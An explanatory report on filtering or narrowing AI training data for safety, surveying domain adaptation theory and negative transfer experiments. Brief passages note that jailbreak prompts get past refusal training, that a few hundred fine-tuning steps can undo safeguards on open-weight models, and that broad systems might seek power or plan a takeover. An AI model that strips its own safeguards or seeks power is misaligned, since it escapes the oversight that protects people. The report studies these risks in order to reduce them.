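# Narrowing a model's training data for safety, and what it costs in generalization

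## What it means to narrow the training data, and why do it

A machine-learning model learns its abilities from examples its developers choose, so they can decide before training what it will be bad at by leaving some examples out. Narrowing means restricting the training data on purpose. Developers who do it for safety hope for a model that is harder to misuse, easier to check, or less able to act on its own. But a model also draws on training data that seems irrelevant to a given task, so removing data can leave it weaker at that task, brittle in unfamiliar conditions, or unable to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

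### Where a model's abilities come from

The models in this report are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. A language model, for example, takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the network. Everything the network learns comes from reducing its errors on the training examples.

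The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images.

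The training distribution is the kinds of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. Training adjusts the model's weights only in response to errors on examples, so a rare subject has little influence on them and an absent one has none. Bengio and colleagues note that general models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe earlier work on an artificial puzzle with many subtasks, in which the time a network took to learn each subtask depended on how often that subtask came up.

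Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into a principle of control: information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. He allowed that a system can infer some things it never read, but only within limits. For example, no system could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. That is an easy case, though, and a model that has read all of chemistry and molecular biology can presumably reconstruct part of a missing chapter. Inputs in use matter too, because a user can always paste the missing chapter into the prompt.

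### Keeping one domain, or removing one

The drastic way to narrow the training data is to keep only data from the target domain, meaning the range of inputs and tasks the model is supposed to handle. For example, a company that wants a coding assistant might train a model from scratch on code alone, perhaps only Python. The result would be a specialist model, meaning one built for a single domain.

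The milder way is to start with the usual broad collection and remove one subject. The developer still gets a general model, competent in many domains, but one trained without virology papers, for example. This is done by data filtering, in which software discards documents, or smaller pieces of text, that match the unwanted subject before or during training. The subject the developer wants the model to be bad at is the forget domain, and everything it should stay good at is the retain domain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology with possible weapons uses out of the data for a general language model. Even the stricter filter discarded only about 8% of the pretraining documents, whereas the Python company discards nearly everything.

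Both approaches require developers to foresee which data will matter. Keeping only the target domain leaves out anything the model will need that they overlooked, while removing a domain leaves in anything dangerous that the filter misses.

Much of what passes for narrow AI was not trained on narrow data. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers of domain-specific models today typically fine-tune a general model on one task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make the same point about policing, where bespoke tools built on a general model can look purpose-built but keep that model's properties. A police force that buys such a tool for drafting reports is still using a model trained on the full range of general data.

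Filtering also differs from more familiar safeguards, which are applied after a model has learned the dangerous material. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge remains, and attackers keep finding prompts that elicit it. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. Unlearning fine-tunes the model to suppress the knowledge itself, but current methods can damage other abilities, and their effects often don't last. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this sort. That matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject rather than uncover what it already knows, and the data and computing this takes is the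 recovery cost. However, the developer must commit to filtering before the most expensive stage of training, and mistakes are hard to correct afterwards. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. It is much easier to tell which documents to discard to remove virology than to remove flattery.

### Three claims about safety

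People who call narrow models safer may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The misuse claim is that the model knows less that a malicious person could exploit. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of virology papers and images of nudity, since image generators trained on such images can produce fake intimate pictures of real people. The claim draws support from Drexler's principle that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. But much of the relevant material is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a filter that hinders a weapon-maker may also hinder a vaccine researcher. Which data the developer removes also matters more than how much, since the Python-only model lacks almost all human knowledge and might still write malware.

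The predictability claim is that a narrow model behaves more reliably within its domain, or at least that its failures are easier to find. Relins and Birks give the fullest argument for it. The developer of a purpose-built tool defines the task in advance, collects examples labelled with the correct output, and trains the model to match those labels. Because inputs and outputs are bounded, an auditor can calculate an error rate, break it down by ethnicity or age, and test which features of the input drove a prediction. Findings from one deployment carry over to the next. Open-ended text can't be audited this way, because most of what people now ask of general models has no agreed standard for a correct answer. Relins and Birks add that narrow tools can still be unsafe, and cite the record of such tools in criminal justice as proof.

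This argument, though, depends mostly on bounding the task and much less on narrowing the training data. Drexler concluded that bounding a model's task does not require bounding its knowledge. A machine translation system, for example, trains on general text and gets better with knowledge of sport, human motives and technical subjects, but it only turns one string of text into another. Relins and Birks might answer that a translation is still free text and can mislead in ways that counting errors would not reveal. That seems right, but it is an objection to free-text output rather than to broad training data. If the output is a risk score or a category, most of the auditing they describe is possible whatever data the model was trained on.

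The autonomy claim is that a narrow system lacks the broad range of skills needed to act in the world without supervision. Michaud and colleagues include it among their reasons for studying narrow AI and mark it as the more speculative one. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the claim without qualification. It argues that a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needs no model of a world that includes itself, and so will never seek power or try to preserve itself. This is plausible for AlphaFold but less reassuring for the Python-only model, because the programs it writes can act in the world. Removing one domain from broad data hardly reduces autonomy, since a general model without virology can still plan, browse and write code.

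### The case for specialist systems

Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task and general ability comes from the collection, as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with general intelligence and its own goals. He argued that developers could constrain these systems from outside without understanding their inner workings. For example, they could control how much knowledge reaches a system, limit its size, and train specialists on focused curricula. He also argued that competition would help, because a developer who optimises a component for speed and cost removes capacity that the task does not use, leaving the component none to spare for planning a takeover.

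In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since a developer can adapt a broad model to a focused role by fine-tuning or prompting. This preserves the idea of bounded services but removes much of the reason for narrow data. Michaud and colleagues also start from the fact that the most competent systems in any one domain are now general. They still see value in smaller models without the unneeded abilities, for both efficiency and safety. Such models may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier for researchers to understand and verify.

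Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, bases a policy on the autonomy claim. He argues that the danger lies where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet in one system, and that developers should instead build "Tool AI" that does not combine all three. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo as capable but narrow and very controllable. He grants that being a tool does not make a system safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Like Drexler, he expects people to combine narrow components into larger systems. These systems would be both general and highly capable, so their safety would depend on how people controlled the whole as well as on how narrow each component was.

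Another argument for narrowing is that it improves performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaFold, whose gains came from training and design aimed at one scientific problem. Even here, the line between narrow and general is unclear. Bengio and colleagues class the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because users can adapt models of its type to many tasks in biology.

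Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brazilian company Aia Context, make the purest recent proposal in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They want models that learn predominantly or only from validated data in one domain and are openly incompetent elsewhere. They trained their demonstration model, Mini-Enedina, on 60,000 computer-generated problems about the bending and fatigue of transmission shafts. It has 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On 6,000 held-out problems, its answers always had the right structure, but at the hardest level it failed to stop correctly 15% of the time.

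### What narrowing may cost

Leitão Filho and colleagues reason that a model of fixed size does better in its own domain if it uses none of its capacity for others. They acknowledge that this assumes the domains are sufficiently independent. The assumption matters because the narrow model may be worse in its target domain if a skill there depends on simpler skills that are more common elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues found such a case in an artificial task, but they also point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on a library of text.

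Adjacent subjects are at risk for a similar reason. Drexler expected that a system for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from mathematics, and that one for translating histories of chemistry would benefit from both chemistry and history. Leitão Filho and colleagues concede that a model trained only on beams cannot transfer anything to plates.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Mini-Enedina was trained on questions that a program generated from templates, and working engineers may phrase theirs quite differently. Aguirre accepts that narrow systems may have weaknesses in edge cases, and that an opponent could exploit some of those weaknesses.

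The least obvious drawback of narrowing is that a model may fail to recognise what its developers removed. Someone who has never heard of nerve agents will not notice that a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions is leading towards one. Drexler thought that broad reading in news, history, law and fiction would let AI systems predict what people disapprove of, and narrowing removes some of that reading. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. In the worst case, a developer gets a model that can follow dangerous instructions and has less basis for objecting to them.

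### What to measure before calling a model safer

Leitão Filho and colleagues write the expected harm from a model as a sum over all domains d:

expected harm = Σ P(d) × ε(d) × H(d)

P(d) is the probability that a question falls in domain d, ε(d) is the model's error rate there, and H(d) is the harm an error causes. A specialist that almost never errs in its own domain and refuses everything else keeps the sum small. But the formula leaves out misuse, where a correct answer causes the harm, and damage an autonomous system does without being asked a question. It also assumes that the model refuses questions outside its domain, which Mini-Enedina does not do. Asked about history or literature, it produces repetitive, incoherent text. A program that takes this text as input might not detect the problem, though a person would notice at once.

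So each claim needs its own tests. For misuse, evaluators need to measure the model's score in the forget domain, its score when the prompt supplies the missing information, and how much effort it takes to recover the missing capability. For predictability, they need to measure error rates on questions that real users write, including under distribution shift, and record whether the model fails outside its domain by refusing, producing gibberish, or stating a confident falsehood. For autonomy, they need to measure how far the model can carry a long task without help, and they should test the whole system it belongs to as well as the model alone. Any loss in generalization shows up in the retain domain, or in the target domain if the developer kept nothing else.

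All of these numbers should be compared with those of a general model of similar size with ordinary safeguards, which would be a fair baseline. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they list fine-tuning a general model on the same 60,000 problems as a priority for future work. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether Mini-Enedina is reliable because of the data left out of its training or simply because the data it was trained on was good.

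## What learning theory predicts about data from other domains

Domain adaptation theory covers models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Its main prediction for narrowing is that data from other domains helps when target data is scarce and stops helping once there is enough target data. Researchers usually developed the theory to decide whether to add data from other domains when they had too little target data, but the same mathematics applies to a developer deciding whether to remove such data.

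### A bound on error in the target domain

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They study yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. A source domain supplies the training data, and the model has to work in a target domain. Each domain consists of a distribution over inputs and a correct label for each input. The model is a single rule from a fixed class, for example all rules that give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a cutoff. For every rule in the class:

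target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

The full version adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled inputs from both domains.

Source error is how often the rule mislabels source examples, and ordinary training reduces it.

For any two rules in the class, we can measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two frequencies across all pairs of rules. If two rules agree on every book review but disagree on a third of kitchenware reviews, the divergence is at least two thirds, and no number of book reviews will show a learner which rule is right about kitchenware. Ben-David and colleagues prefer this measure to more familiar distances between distributions because it ignores differences that no rule in the class could detect.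 It also needs no labels. They approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than chance, the domains are close.

Joint error is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in the class achieves. For reviews it should be small, since people praise novels and kitchen appliances in much the same words. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by most of the same authors, mention the opposite extreme, in which every target label is the reverse of the source label. The source labels then determine the target labels, but a rule that fits the source gets the target wrong.

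The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule, h*. The trained rule's target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. The two rules can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

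### Weighing target data against the rest

Most developers have some target data. Ben-David and colleagues let the learner minimise a weighted error, with weight a on the target data and 1 − a on the source data. Complete narrowing means a = 1. Pooling all the examples equally means setting a to the target's share of them. With constants and logarithms dropped, the bound on how far the trained rule falls short of the best rule in the class is:

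√d × √(a²/mT + (1 − a)²/mS) + (1 − a) × A

Here mT and mS are the numbers of target and source examples. The complexity of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The total divergence, A, is half the divergence above plus the joint error. The first part of the formula is the error from having a limited sample, and more data reduces it. The second part is the error from learning from the wrong domain, which more source data does not reduce.

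Take d = 10, A = 0.1 and 10,000 source examples.

| Target examples | Target data alone | All examples pooled equally | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.129 (a = 0.04) |
| 800 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.108 (a = 0.52) |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.032 (a = 1) |

These figures can be compared with one another, but they are not error rates because the constants have been dropped. Discarding the source data more than doubles the bound with 100 target examples, while pooling the source and target data equally more than doubles it with 10,000 target examples. In between, equal pooling already gives a larger bound than target data alone, but a careful weighting gives a smaller bound than either.

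The point at which source data stops helping is easy to find. As a function of a, the bound is convex, so its graph has a single dip. At a = 1 the first part of the formula has slope √(d/mT) and the second has slope −A, which makes the total slope √(d/mT) − A. If this is positive, shifting a little weight to the source data lowers the bound. If it is zero or negative, the bound falls all the way to a = 1, and target data alone is best. The switch happens at:

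mT = d/A²

In the example, the threshold is 10/0.01 = 1,000 target examples. It does not depend on the number of source examples. Beyond it, even infinite source data would not help, because that would still leave an error of A = 0.1, which 1,000 target examples reach on their own. Halving A would quadruple the threshold, and doubling d would double it. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, use the same logic to give a simple rule, which is to pool all the data if the estimated A is below some multiple of √(d/mT) and otherwise use only target data.

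Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. They could not use the bound to predict error rates, because for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone exceeded one half, the error rate of random guessing. Instead, they compared the shape of the bound with the shape of the measured error. More distant sources gave higher error on clothing, the best weight on target data rose as the amount of target data grew, and the weight that minimised their approximate bound also gave low error in practice. With their figures for DVDs, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews. The same formula gives about 2,600 for books and 14,000 for kitchenware, using the distances that Blitzer and colleagues list for those products.

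Judging each domain separately can mislead, though. Blitzer and colleagues describe a learner that predicts a person's sex from height, using training data with more women than men. The imbalance makes it put the height cutoff in the wrong place, and giving the men more weight corrects the cutoff by making the mixture match the target. Neither group would be useful alone, because all its examples have the same label. Similarly, a developer who discards every domain that looks far from the target could lose part of a mixture that would have matched it.

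### How far to trust the bounds

A model with a lower upper bound on its error is not necessarily better, especially when the bounds are this loose. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated the most promising existing bounds on image classification. All were vacuous, meaning they allowed error rates so high that they guaranteed nothing. Newer techniques tightened them considerably.

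The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the divergence depends on the worst pair of rules in the class, and training may never come near that pair. The divergence is also intractable to compute exactly, according to *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), because its definition ranges over every classifier in the class. That paper builds on an alternative from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, in which the learner first runs a test on labelled training data and unlabelled target data, and certifies its model only if the test passes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to some neural networks. But even for a single artificial neuron, the computing time that a broad family of algorithms needs rises steeply as the permitted error falls.

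A more serious limitation for safety is that the bounds concern average error on a target the developer has specified. A dangerous failure on one input in 100,000 adds only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, which is far too little to matter in any of these formulas. The guarantee also doesn't apply to inputs from outside the target. The theory therefore covers only part of the predictability claim, and it has almost nothing to do with misuse, where the developer wants high error in the forget domain.

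If the retain domain is the target and a data filter discards 8% of the examples, as the stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues did, the sampling part of the bound rises by only about 4% and the mismatch part disappears. Filtering therefore appears to do almost no harm on average. But the subjects next to the forget domain, such as the rest of biology, make up a small share of the retain domain, so performance on them could drop badly without moving the average much.

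### What a network takes from other data

The bounds also treat the class of rules as fixed, which makes them hard to apply when a developer is choosing between a small specialist model and a large general one. A richer class has a higher d, which raises the threshold. It also contains more pairs of rules that might disagree, so the divergence stays the same or grows, while the joint error stays the same or shrinks. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

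A neural network learns its own features, the combinations of inputs it uses to compute its answers, and these depend on what it trained on first. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) worked out the consequences exactly for deep linear networks, simplified networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They pretrained a network on unlimited source data and then trained it on a limited target sample. The two tasks had the same inputs but different correct weights. They measured how much the tasks differed by the angle between the two sets of weights.

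After pretraining, the network kept only the one combination of inputs that the source task needed. If the developer then freezes those features and retrains only the last layer, the error can't fall below the squared sine of the angle between the source and target tasks. At 30 degrees that minimum is 0.25. With the noise level in the experiments, a network trained from scratch on target data has lower error than the pretrained one once target examples outnumber input dimensions by 16%. Fine-tuning the whole network removes the minimum. Pretraining then matters only when there are fewer target examples than input dimensions, in which case it helps if the angle is below 60 degrees and does harm if the angle is larger.

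Because the inputs are identical in this setup, the Ben-David divergence is zero. Only the joint error distinguishes helpful from harmful pretraining, and a developer can't estimate it without labelled target data. Tahir and colleagues also proved that several common distances between datasets need not predict whether transfer succeeds. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) adds that a large, clean source dataset can still do harm if it shares only a weak signal with the target, because the inherited weights are so large that they amplify noise. Researchers have also measured this effect, called negative transfer, in practice. But narrow pretraining is risky too, because a network that loses the features its first task didn't require has little to transfer if the target later changes.

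The Ben-David bounds on target error rise with any difference in coverage between domains. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that such a difference can also reduce error in regression, where the model predicts a number. They assume that the same labelling rule holds in every domain and that domains differ only in how strongly various patterns show up. A model soon learns the patterns that are common in the target domain, and most of its remaining error comes from rare ones. Training on another domain can help it learn those rare patterns if they appear much more often there.

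Wu and colleagues proved that a mixture can make error fall at a faster rate than either dataset alone. The other data must cover the rare patterns heavily enough, and its amount must grow more slowly than the amount of target data, but not too slowly. With the parameters of one of their simulations, their formulas imply that ten times as much target data divides the error by about 5.9, or by about 7.5 if the developer also adds other data in an amount that grows as the 0.75 power of the target data. This method has no threshold beyond which it stops working, because data that follows the same labelling rule never misleads the learner.

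They tested the idea on a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target data was text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and the other data came from six other collections. Training on the mixture improved the model faster than training on either part alone when the other data grew as the 1.25 power of the target data, but not when the exponent was 0.75 or 1.75. The theory puts the useful exponents below 1, so the experiment supports the general pattern but not the formula. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists extending transfer theory from linear models to modern architectures as an open problem.

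### Competition for a model's capacity

In the worked example above, the developer adds source data to the available target data. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to train on less of one to train on more of the other, and the extra domain also takes up room in the model. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) assume that domains share basic skills, such as grammar and arithmetic, and differ in rarer, specialised ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its training error most. Its loss in a domain then comes from the specialised skills it didn't learn, plus noise in the skills it has seen too rarely in training.

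Dai and Zheng tested their formula on 64 language models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted it to some of the models, and it predicted the losses of the others with an average error of 1.5%. If a developer cares equally about several domains, the formula gives extra weight to the ones that are harder to learn. If the developer cares about only one domain, the best choice is to train only on that domain, because both sources of loss shrink as its share of the data rises.

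That is the strongest theoretical support for narrowing in this literature, but it assumes that fresh target data never runs out and that the model learns all the shared basic skills whatever the mixture. Narrow data may not teach some of those skills, however much of it there is. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), how a model divides its capacity among domains depends on its size as well as on the mixture, so a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one.

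### When target data is not enough

The Ben-David bounds assume that the learner finds the rule with the lowest training error, which real training can fail to do. A standard example is parity, where the label depends on whether certain hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. If some labels are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient way to learn the rule from random strings, even though enough examples would determine it. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a sequence of altered training distributions that makes the problem tractable in experiments, and reports that mixing answers of different lengths can also help with hard tasks. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that efficient learners can master some classes of rules from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution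 itself. For tasks like these, the threshold d/A² is irrelevant because the learner can't make use of more target data. These tasks are artificial, however, and we can't determine from theory alone how many useful skills resemble them.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested how the range of training tasks affects performance on tasks outside that range. It studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The rules in training all pointed within a certain angle of one direction. When that angle was small, the networks learned a specialised solution that failed on rules pointing the opposite way. Once it reached about 120 degrees, they learned a general solution that worked for rules pointing in any direction. A developer could not have told from error on the training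 tasks alone which solution a network had learned.

Even so, broader data is not always better. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied a similar problem and found that when pretraining includes few distinct tasks, concentrating them on fewer directions than the target covers can lower error on the target. This is because the model learns a few directions well instead of many badly. The advantage fades as the number of distinct tasks grows, and too much concentration does harm. Scarcity thus favours borrowing data in the Ben-David setting, where the developer can add examples, and concentrating it in this one, where the number of tasks is fixed.

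## Experiments in which extra data made models worse

Training a model on data from another domain can make it worse on its target domain. Researchers have measured this effect, called negative transfer, in image recognition, medicine and language modelling. It has several causes, and narrowing the training data would remove only some of them.

### A definition and a filter

The formal definition comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let A be a training algorithm, S the source data and T the target data, and let R be the target error of the model that A produces. Negative transfer occurs when:

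R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

Here ∅ means no source data, and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. Both sides must use the same algorithm. If we compared the best algorithm with source data to the best algorithm without it, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm can ignore the source data.

The gap depends on how much the two domains differ, especially on whether similar inputs have the same correct labels in both. It also depends on the algorithm, since some methods rely more heavily on mismatched examples. More labelled target data has two opposing effects. It improves the model the developer could have trained without the source data, so the source data is more likely to do harm, much as the theoretical threshold implies. But it also helps the algorithm identify which source examples agree with the target.

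To study these factors, Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted source data, adding noise to some images and giving random labels to some. In one task, a network had to recognise objects in photographs from a good camera, with product pictures from Amazon as the source data. The network was designed to learn features on which the two domains look alike. At a corruption rate of 70%, the source data helped when the target images had no labels. When 30% of the target training images had labels, the same source data lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. When half of them had labels, even uncorrupted Amazon pictures lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. However, source data still helped in a test on two very similar domains, where the researchers added noise to every source image but left the labels correct.

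Their remedy filters the source data during training. A second network, the discriminator, takes an example and its label and estimates the probability D that the example came from the target domain. The algorithm multiplies each source example's contribution to the training error by D/(1 − D). An example with D = 0.5 counts in full, while one with D = 0.1 counts for a ninth.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on eight tasks with heavy corruption and at most three labelled target images per class. It raised the network's average accuracy from 47.0% to 57.4%. Using the source data had lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average, but with the filter it raised accuracy by 7.4. The filter improved all six methods they tried. But on the Amazon task, with 30% corruption and labels on 10% of the target images, the learned filter reached 60.7%, while an ideal filter that dropped every corrupted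 example reached 85.4%. Random labels are also a crude kind of mismatch, and mismatches in real data can be more systematic.

### Hospitals that a model can recognise

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied four public chest X-ray datasets, each from a different hospital source and each with at least 100,000 images. They used nine yes-or-no labels: seven for conditions such as pneumonia, one for the presence of any of those conditions, and one for no finding. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on the first hospital's data with one trained on data from both, for a total of 108 settings.

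The researchers tested every network on images from both hospitals and split those images into four groups, sick and healthy patients from each hospital. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Average accuracy can be high even if a network misses nearly every sick patient from one hospital.

Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues held the number of training images constant, this share rose to 51%.

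The proposed explanation is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect any real connection. Disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Pooling the collections therefore creates a link between hospital and disease that exists in neither alone. An invented example shows why a network would use this link. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 images, with 60% of A's and 10% of B's coming from sick patients, and the visible signs of disease give the right answer 70% of the time in every group.

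| Group | Images | Correct using signs of disease | Correct using "A is sick, B is healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 600 | 420 | 600 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 400 | 280 | 0 |
| Sick, hospital B | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 900 | 630 | 900 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 1,500 (75%) |

The rule that ignores the patient has the higher average accuracy, so training favours it, even though it is wrong about every sick patient at B. A real network would combine both clues, which would hurt the two middle groups less.

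The images contain clues to which hospital they came from. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of eight by eight pixels at the centre. Networks trained only to detect disease also picked up this information. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others, as we would expect if the networks used the shortcut. But part of the loss may simply come from adding mostly healthy patients, which can make a network less likely to diagnose disease in anyone. The harm tended to be greater when the added hospital had less disease.

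Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that when a disease is hard to see, a network relies more on signs of which hospital the image came from.

The researchers tried to break the link by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. In the invented example, this would leave only 67 of B's 900 healthy images. Knowing which hospital an image came from would then not help predict disease, but the developer would lose over 40% of the training data.

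Balancing beat plain pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, and in 33 of those it also beat training on a single hospital's data. It helped most where disease rates differed most. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because it discards data. It failed most often for atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. Matching the overall disease rates doesn't guarantee that hospital and disease are unrelated among images that look alike, so a network may still learn to rely on a link between them.

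These counts imply that training on a single hospital's data was the best of the three options in only 14 of the 108 settings, or 13%. The 43% figure therefore makes the case for narrowing look stronger than it is, because a developer who knows about the shortcut can often remove it and keep the second hospital's data.

### Choosing which data to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to predict which hospital's data would improve a model, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models to predict which patients would die and scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. With a simple statistical model, adding one hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

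Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart, much like the one Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate divergence, was a better guide. Models tended to transfer worse when the classifier could separate the records more easily, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

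Still, the score was useful for choosing which hospitals to add. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the most similar hospitals also reduced accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%, although Shen and colleagues attributed this to small samples. The effect of adding data also depended on the type of model. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

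### Target data that covers only some classes

Even data from the target domain can make a model worse if it leaves out some of the classes. *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (Banatt, Rajendran and Packer, 2023) showed this with coloured handwritten digits. A network trained on red digits from 5 to 9 recognised green digits in the same range 97.2% of the time. When the researchers added green digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, that accuracy fell to zero. Every green digit in training was 4 or lower, so the network learned to rule out the higher digits for any green image.

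This comparison is a little unfair because the first network was trained only on digits 5 to 9, so it had fewer possible wrong answers. But a network trained on all ten digits in red scored 96.2% on green digits, so the larger number of possible answers can't explain the collapse.

Real images gave similar results. In one test, the network had to recognise sketches of certain objects after seeing only photographs of them. Adding sketches of other objects to the training data cut its accuracy from 65.4% to 0.4%. Accuracy fell in 23 of 24 such pairings across two standard datasets, and seven training methods designed to handle differences between domains did not solve the problem. The harm began to fade once the training data also included images of the tested objects in the tested style (such as sketches), numbering about 5–20% of the images used as substitutes (such as photographs). Banatt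 and colleagues did not test very large models.

### Interference in language models

Experiments on language models usually fix the total amount of training, so added data displaces other text. A lower score may come from the loss of that text, which would not be negative transfer in Wang and colleagues' sense.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, removed either mathematics or code from a collection of 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and replaced it with more of the remaining data. They counted only bare programs as code, so text that mixes code with explanation stayed in the data throughout. Models trained with code scored 14% lower on mathematics on average than models trained without it. Most of the loss was on hard problems, and scores on a test of school-level arithmetic barely fell. Mathematics data raised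 scores on one set of programming-contest problems by 37%, but lowered scores on a test of reasoning about code by 17%. Zhao and colleagues think text that mixes code with explanation may explain why earlier studies found that code improves reasoning.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 existing open models to estimate which domains of training data help one another. They found that mathematics and code reinforce each other, while books and encyclopedias interfere with coding. Because these findings are correlations, they also trained small models to check them. The mixture they expected to be best beat the one they expected to be worst in all six comparisons. However, an equal blend of all domains once beat the expected best mixture and once clearly lost to the expected worst, so their estimates seem more reliable for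 extreme mixtures than for ordinary ones.

If interference arises because domains compete for the model's limited capacity, as Dai and Zheng propose, it should fade as models grow. The best evidence that it does comes from models trained on two languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. After twice as many tokens, a bilingual model has seen as much of the target language as the monolingual model, so if it is still worse, the second language hurt it. On average, the bilingual models were still worse, though less so when the two languages shared a script.

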